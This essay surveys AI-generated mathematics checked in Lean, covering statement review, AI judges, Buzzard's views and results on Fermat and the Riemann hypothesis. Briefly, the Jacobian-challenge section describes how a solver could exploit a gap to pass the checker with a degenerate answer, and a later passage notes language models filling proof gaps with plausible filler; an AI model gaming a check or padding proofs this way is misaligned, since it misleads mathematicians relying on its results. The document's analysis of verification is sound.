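People could write an important statement once, by hand, and leave the proof to any AI system. The mathematician Johan Commelin proposed this on Lean Zulip (2024) for the classification of finite simple groups, two years before Axiom's proof. He wanted to start from a statement for an older version of Lean that van Doorn had presented in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019). Lean-eval also separates writing statements from proving them. According to Lean's site, every new problem will be carefully reviewed and should need at most about a page of setup beyond Mathlib.

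This saves work because many provers can share one reviewed statement. But human reviewers make mistakes, as the AI audits of the Annals statements showed. Review also has to continue after the first release. For example, Guu's project joined two libraries that used different versions of Lean and Mathlib, so someone has to check that the updated definitions still mean the same thing.

AI could supply the missing definitions much faster than people can. In November Axiom released 16 million lines of algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents them as a library for others to import. The Annals team is considering using definitions from Tau Ceti in future statements, but says each would need careful review to keep the dataset trustworthy. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, carries a notice that people still need to verify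 its statements.

#### Test lemmas

Reviewers can also test a definition instead of reading all of it. Guu imagines a library whose `IsPrime` definition wrongly requires a prime to be greater than 3. Anyone who tried to prove the lemma "2 is prime" would discover the mistake at once.

No other simple group has the same number of elements as a sporadic group, so two lemmas are enough to identify one: that the defined group is simple and that it has the right size. Höhn (2026) proves both for 15 of the 26 sporadic groups in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*. These proofs apply to Höhn's own constructions, so somebody would still have to connect them to the definitions in Tau Ceti. Size does not identify every group of Lie type, because some orthogonal and symplectic groups have equal sizes. Höhn tells these apart by counting classes of elements of order two.

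The Monster is not among the 15, but its definition has been checked in another way. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) reports a proof that Axiom's Monster is isomorphic to the symmetry group of the moonshine module, a structure whose symmetries should form the Monster. If Axiom had defined the wrong group, the definition of the module would have to be wrong in a matching way.

The same library shows why such tests need to cover more than the main theorems. After a report from an outside reviewer, its developers found 97 declarations, none of them main theorems, whose hypotheses nothing can satisfy. They marked these declarations "vacuous — do not cite".

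#### The Jacobian challenges

Sometimes a short list of properties determines an object completely, so a reviewer can ignore its construction. Lean-eval has two problems about Jacobians, which are geometric groups attached to curves. In Lean's problem list, the one on compact Riemann surfaces is named the "Buzzard challenge" and the algebraic one the "Merten challenge".

Lean's leaderboard credits Axiom's system with solving the Merten challenge and shows what a solver has to provide. The challenge file leaves the definition of the Jacobian blank and lists conditions it must meet. The main condition is that, for a curve C and a point P on it, any map from C to an abelian variety (a certain kind of geometric group) that sends P to zero must factor through the Jacobian in exactly one way. Any two abelian varieties that meet this condition are isomorphic, so a reviewer has about a page to read.

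Even this page has a gap, because every condition that ties the Jacobian to the curve assumes a point P with coordinates in the base field, and some curves have no such point. The curve 3x³ + 4y³ + 5z³ = 0 over the rational numbers is a well-known example. Its genus is 1 and its Jacobian is an elliptic curve. But the solver also supplies the definition of the genus, so the conditions would allow a solver to give this curve genus 0 and a Jacobian consisting of a single point. An honest solver would not do this, but Comparator could not reject a solution that did. The Buzzard challenge cannot have the same gap, because a compact Riemann surface always has points.

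#### AI judges

AI models can also compare formal and informal statements directly. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded it at least 9 out of 10. On 59 translations of university-level statements, the rule's verdicts matched those of the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations it accepted. Any two reviewers agreed in only 76 to 91% of cases, so human judgment is not a perfect standard here either.

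GPT-5.2 was much less reliable when it rejected translations by newer models. It rejected 54 by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a second review, also by AI models, found real errors in only 4. If that review is right, the best AI translators now make few mistakes on textbook statements.

More advanced material is harder to judge. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 200 graduate-level items, and GPT-5.2 judged 86% of the definitions and 80% of the theorem statements correctly.

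*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to match each part of a statement with the corresponding code and mark every defect. GPT-6 Astra could usually tell whether a formal statement had a defect, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful items) of 93.1%. But it found all the defects in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. The researchers also withheld the surrounding text from some items, so that nobody could tell which meaning was intended. Astra recognized this in 28.2% of those cases and otherwise gave a definite verdict.

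A model like this is useful for flagging defects, but fixing the one it reports may leave others. The Annals team ran three AI audits in succession and had people review the findings. The models caught mistakes that human reviewers had missed, which is evidence against the premise that a person has to make the comparison. But people still decided which findings were right, and none of these tests involved anything like 5,600 lines of connected definitions.

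### Correct but not useful

Even a faithful statement with a valid proof may be of little use to mathematicians. This is the main concern of the October 2026 post by Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues. They argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a Lean proof is valuable only for what it offers beyond correctness. They want code that helps people generalize results, find connections between fields and improve definitions.

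Avigad and colleagues give the example of a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on sphere packing, which they say the company Math, Inc. "tried to hijack" with AI in February 2026. The original team found that cleaning up the AI-generated code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and wrote a better formalization of the eight-dimensional result, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value for the same reason. A benchmark like lean-eval cannot detect this problem because, according to Lean's site, lean-eval does not measure whether code is readable or reusable.

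They accept that correctness matters more when a result is new and the written proof is hard to follow, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. But they consider a poor formalization of known results worse than none, because it could discourage people from doing the work properly. They praise two AI results, OpenAI's on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because both contributed to understanding and other mathematicians have built on them.

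## Buzzard's judgments of headline AI results

In 2023 Buzzard did not think that any computer was reasoning about mathematics. In his talk *Will computers prove theorems?* that year, he compared two ways to get a machine to prove that there are infinitely many primes. One used a language model, and the other used a Lean tactic, a command that looks for a proof automatically. The tactic found a proof in Mathlib, which Buzzard labelled "cheating" because a person had written that proof, a variant of Euclid's, and translated it into Lean. He concluded that no machine was at any point doing anything close to "thinking by itself". A few months later, in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (2024), he asked whether computers would soon help mathematicians to reason and whether they would one day reason themselves.

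### FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of hard problems that the research organization Epoch AI keeps secret. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) puts the best score a month earlier at around 2%. The o3 score surprised Buzzard because he had believed that AI was still at undergraduate level, according to *Can AI do maths yet?* (Best of AI, 2024), a summary of his Xena post on the result.

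Buzzard's doubts about FrontierMath were not about misformalization, since the test has no formal statements and asks for no proofs. Each question has a definite answer that a computer can check, usually a number. Keeping the questions secret keeps them out of the models' training data, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing which ones a model got right. Scientific American describes three original tiers, at undergraduate, graduate and research level, so a score of 25% could come mostly from the easier questions.

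A right answer may also be a guess. On Lean Zulip in April 2025, Buzzard repeated the mathematician Daniel Litt's point that guessing a number is sometimes much easier than proving the guess correct. For example, anyone who adds up enough terms of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … will get about 1.6449, and can find out that the sum is π²/6 without knowing why.

Others had fewer reservations at first. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, was shocked by the score and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The public later got access to a smaller model, which scored 20%, and the essay concludes that the initial response had been an overreaction.

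Buzzard was right to be careful about what 25% on FrontierMath meant, but Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% by September 2026. By then they had also proved research theorems in full, which can't be done by guessing a numerical answer.

Buzzard also wrote in his December post that mathematicians would rather have a system that proves a theorem correctly and explains what makes the proof work than one that produces numbers. AI systems have since become much better at proving theorems correctly than at explaining what makes the proofs work.

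### The Olympiad and the need for a verifier

In the same Zulip discussion, Buzzard argued that AI needed "a trusted verifier" such as Lean to get beyond its current level. He had seen language models' answers to the December 2024 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, and called them "abysmal". By contrast, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad with proofs written in Lean. The description of his May lecture, *Will Computers prove theorems?* (2025), similarly describes language models as great for brainstorming big ideas but very poor at details.

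In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary language, without a proof checker. This counted against Buzzard's position, because it showed that AI could find correct proofs without a checker, at least at that level. But his case that people need one to trust AI proofs became stronger in 2026, when the proofs became too long to read.

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* cites Buzzard in support of another reservation, that Olympiad questions are unlike research problems, which can take nine years instead of nine hours. This doubt about ability lasted less than a year. The article also quotes a complaint about reporting from Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, who said his organization could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used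 and whether people had helped.

Early in 2026 researchers reported that they had used AI to solve a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1975 and to check the proof in Lean. Buzzard was still skeptical, citing the lack of guardrails and the risk of misformalization, but he admitted that the situation could change quickly.

### The unit distance counterexample

This changed on May 20, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows barely faster than n, meaning that for any ε > 0 it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. A disproof requires a fixed ε > 0 and arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

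Buzzard explains in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that the counterexample relies on a deep theorem of number theory that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s. Several mathematicians with early access said they believed the argument. Buzzard writes that he knew many of them and trusted a few. His first question was whether anyone had formalized the counterexample in Lean, and nobody had.

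Six days later Michael Freedman, a Fields medalist and the chief science officer of Logical Intelligence, told him that the company's system had formalized the entire paper. Buzzard and his postdoc Thomas Browning read the code and found it proved only that the counterexample exists if the Golod–Shafarevich theorem is true. The code did not prove the theorem itself, whose proof takes more than 100 pages.

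The implication was a real achievement, and mathematicians already accepted the theorem it assumes. But someone who hears that a result is "formalized in Lean" may well assume that Lean has checked everything down to the axioms. The command `#print axioms` would not reveal the hypothesis, because a hypothesis is part of the statement and does not appear in the list of axioms. Someone has to read the statement to notice the hypothesis, and then check that it correctly states the real theorem.

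A month later, on June 26, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization that closed that gap and assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Under his direction, OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, whereas Mathlib's 2.3 million lines took nine years.

The proof needed large parts of global class field theory, a subject from the early 20th century that still has no short proofs. In 2025, Buzzard had helped run a summer school on formalizing class field theory, and at the time the global case "seemed like a fantasy" to him. He ran Alexeev's code in a sandbox and saw that it did prove hard theorems in the subject. In the July Xena post, he writes that this was perhaps when he realized that large AI-generated developments of mathematics are inevitable.

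By then few people questioned whether the counterexample was correct. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, describes the result as correct and discusses its effect on how mathematicians check proofs, credit ideas and keep research open to everyone.

### Two more counterexamples in July

When a formal statement is easy to read, Buzzard can accept an AI result within minutes. On July 11 a colleague sent him a 12-page PDF with Sol's answer to a 60-year-old question from Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with n elements, combining n copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the same rule holds for finite group schemes, the counterpart of finite groups in algebraic geometry.

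Buzzard, who had once spent a week on the problem, replied that he would not read AI-generated mathematics in prose and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he received 1,076 lines written by Anthropic's model Fable. In less than five minutes he confirmed that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it asserted that a counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled. The counterexample is a group scheme of order 4 that breaks the rule.

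Eight days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture predicted that a map defined by polynomials can be reversed if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. The determinant of Alpöge's map is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place. By the time Buzzard woke up the next morning, somebody had checked the result in Lean. "I think it's a great time to be alive, personally," he told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*.

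In the same interview, Buzzard said that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof. Such a proof has hundreds of steps, and language models tend to fill gaps with plausible filler because, unlike a human colleague, they have no reputation to lose. Four months later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made this doubt outdated. The tendency he described may well persist, but Lean rejects filler, so a model that works with Lean has to replace it with a real argument.

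He also called machines "abysmal" at asking questions, saying that their questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false. The headline results since then provide little evidence either way, because people posed the problems.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard had a five-year grant of about £1 million to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic formalized one in 11 days. When the company emailed him, he assumed the message came from a crank. After reading it properly, he withheld judgment until the code compiled, then ran Comparator on the code. He reported on September 4, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), that "it checks out".

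According to the post, it is enough to prove the theorem for n = 4 and for odd primes, because every n from 3 upward is a multiple of one of these, and a solution for n would give a solution for each of its factors. Anthropic's main argument works only for primes of 17 or more. Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and Rodriguez had already formalized the theorem for the odd "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so the two arguments together cover every odd prime.

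Buzzard wrote that Anthropic's work "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was true, and Anthropic's code follows a 1995 exposition of the original proof, while he is formalizing a more modern proof. Anthropic went much further than his project promised to go in proving the theorem, since the project would only reduce it to results from the 1980s. But he had also promised his funder to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document that helps people explore the modern proof. He didn't expect Anthropic to do that.

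The speed excited him. If AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, he expects it to start checking new research as it appears. This would make refereeing less painful and expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down. He is particularly curious about the Langlands program, a large part of modern number theory, because he worries that some of its arguments are incomplete.

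Asher drew a more ambitious conclusion from the same proof. He argued that autoformalization now works at scale and that people should use it to build a formal library of all known mathematics. Avigad and colleagues, including Buzzard, share that goal but would pursue it more slowly. They agree with Asher about what AI can do but disagree about whether a fast formalization would be useful.

### OpenAI's October papers

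OpenAI released a batch of mathematics papers in October. Buzzard counts 722 papers, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counts 377 proofs. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Three papers without any Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

For about 38 of the papers with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. In his November Xena post, Buzzard explains that some of this code proves only intermediate results. His impression is that OpenAI published before all the formalizations were complete.

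His example is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. In algebraic geometry, a local ring describes a space near a single point, and its multiplicity is a whole number that measures how far the space is from being smooth there. The multiplicity is 1 at a smooth point and 2 where a curve crosses itself once. Lech conjectured that the multiplicity cannot go down under a "flat" map from one local ring to another, roughly a map without sudden jumps.

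OpenAI claims in its paper to prove this with no restriction on the dimension, residue field or characteristic. However, the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary "already an impressive achievement", but the conjecture itself depends on the written proof.

That is a problem because the written proofs are hard to read. Avigad and colleagues found "astonishing and important mathematics" in the release, but wrote that most of the papers are impenetrable and that many differ from their Lean code in subtle or significant ways. This is a fault in the reporting, and OpenAI could fix much of it by listing which numbered results in each paper the code proves. None of this shows that the conjecture is false or that the model failed to prove it.

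### Excitement and its critics

On October 1, in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard wrote that he was "extremely excited about the future of our field". This differs greatly from his 2023 talk. In July he had even called it "crazy" for a PhD student not to pay $200 a month for an AI subscription, which drew the objection that students are not that rich.

In the October post, Buzzard acknowledges that many of his colleagues are upset and sorts their reactions by the stages of grief. Under "denial" he puts the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members commit to not publishing AI-generated work. Under "bargaining" he puts an advisory group of senior mathematicians that asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. He says that he does not mean this as criticism and that some of these people will deny that they are grieving. They have a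 point, because some of their objections are arguments that need an answer, and calling them a stage of grief treats them as feelings that will pass.

One such argument comes from Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist and prominent member of the association. It concerns the rank of elliptic curves, which measures how large their supply of rational points is. When Elkies and Klagsbrun found a curve of rank 29, they gave a geometric explanation. More recent curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only equations, and Scholze says mathematicians did not really learn anything from them. Buzzard largely accepts this argument. He writes that the deepest AI proofs have typically come with a poorly written paper or none, and that a Lean proof gives little clue to where the new ideas are.

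The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case so far. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released it on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean, made with Claude. There was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof by going through Buzzard's four questions. The first was easy this time because experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, so nobody had to rely on definitions from Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis but not the generalized version Alpöge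 had announced, which is a stronger statement and needs its own comparison.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that AI proofs have done neither. Their objection gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, since none of the four questions depends on anyone understanding the argument. But what they want from a proof is close to what Buzzard asked for in December 2024, when he wanted AI to explain what makes a proof work.
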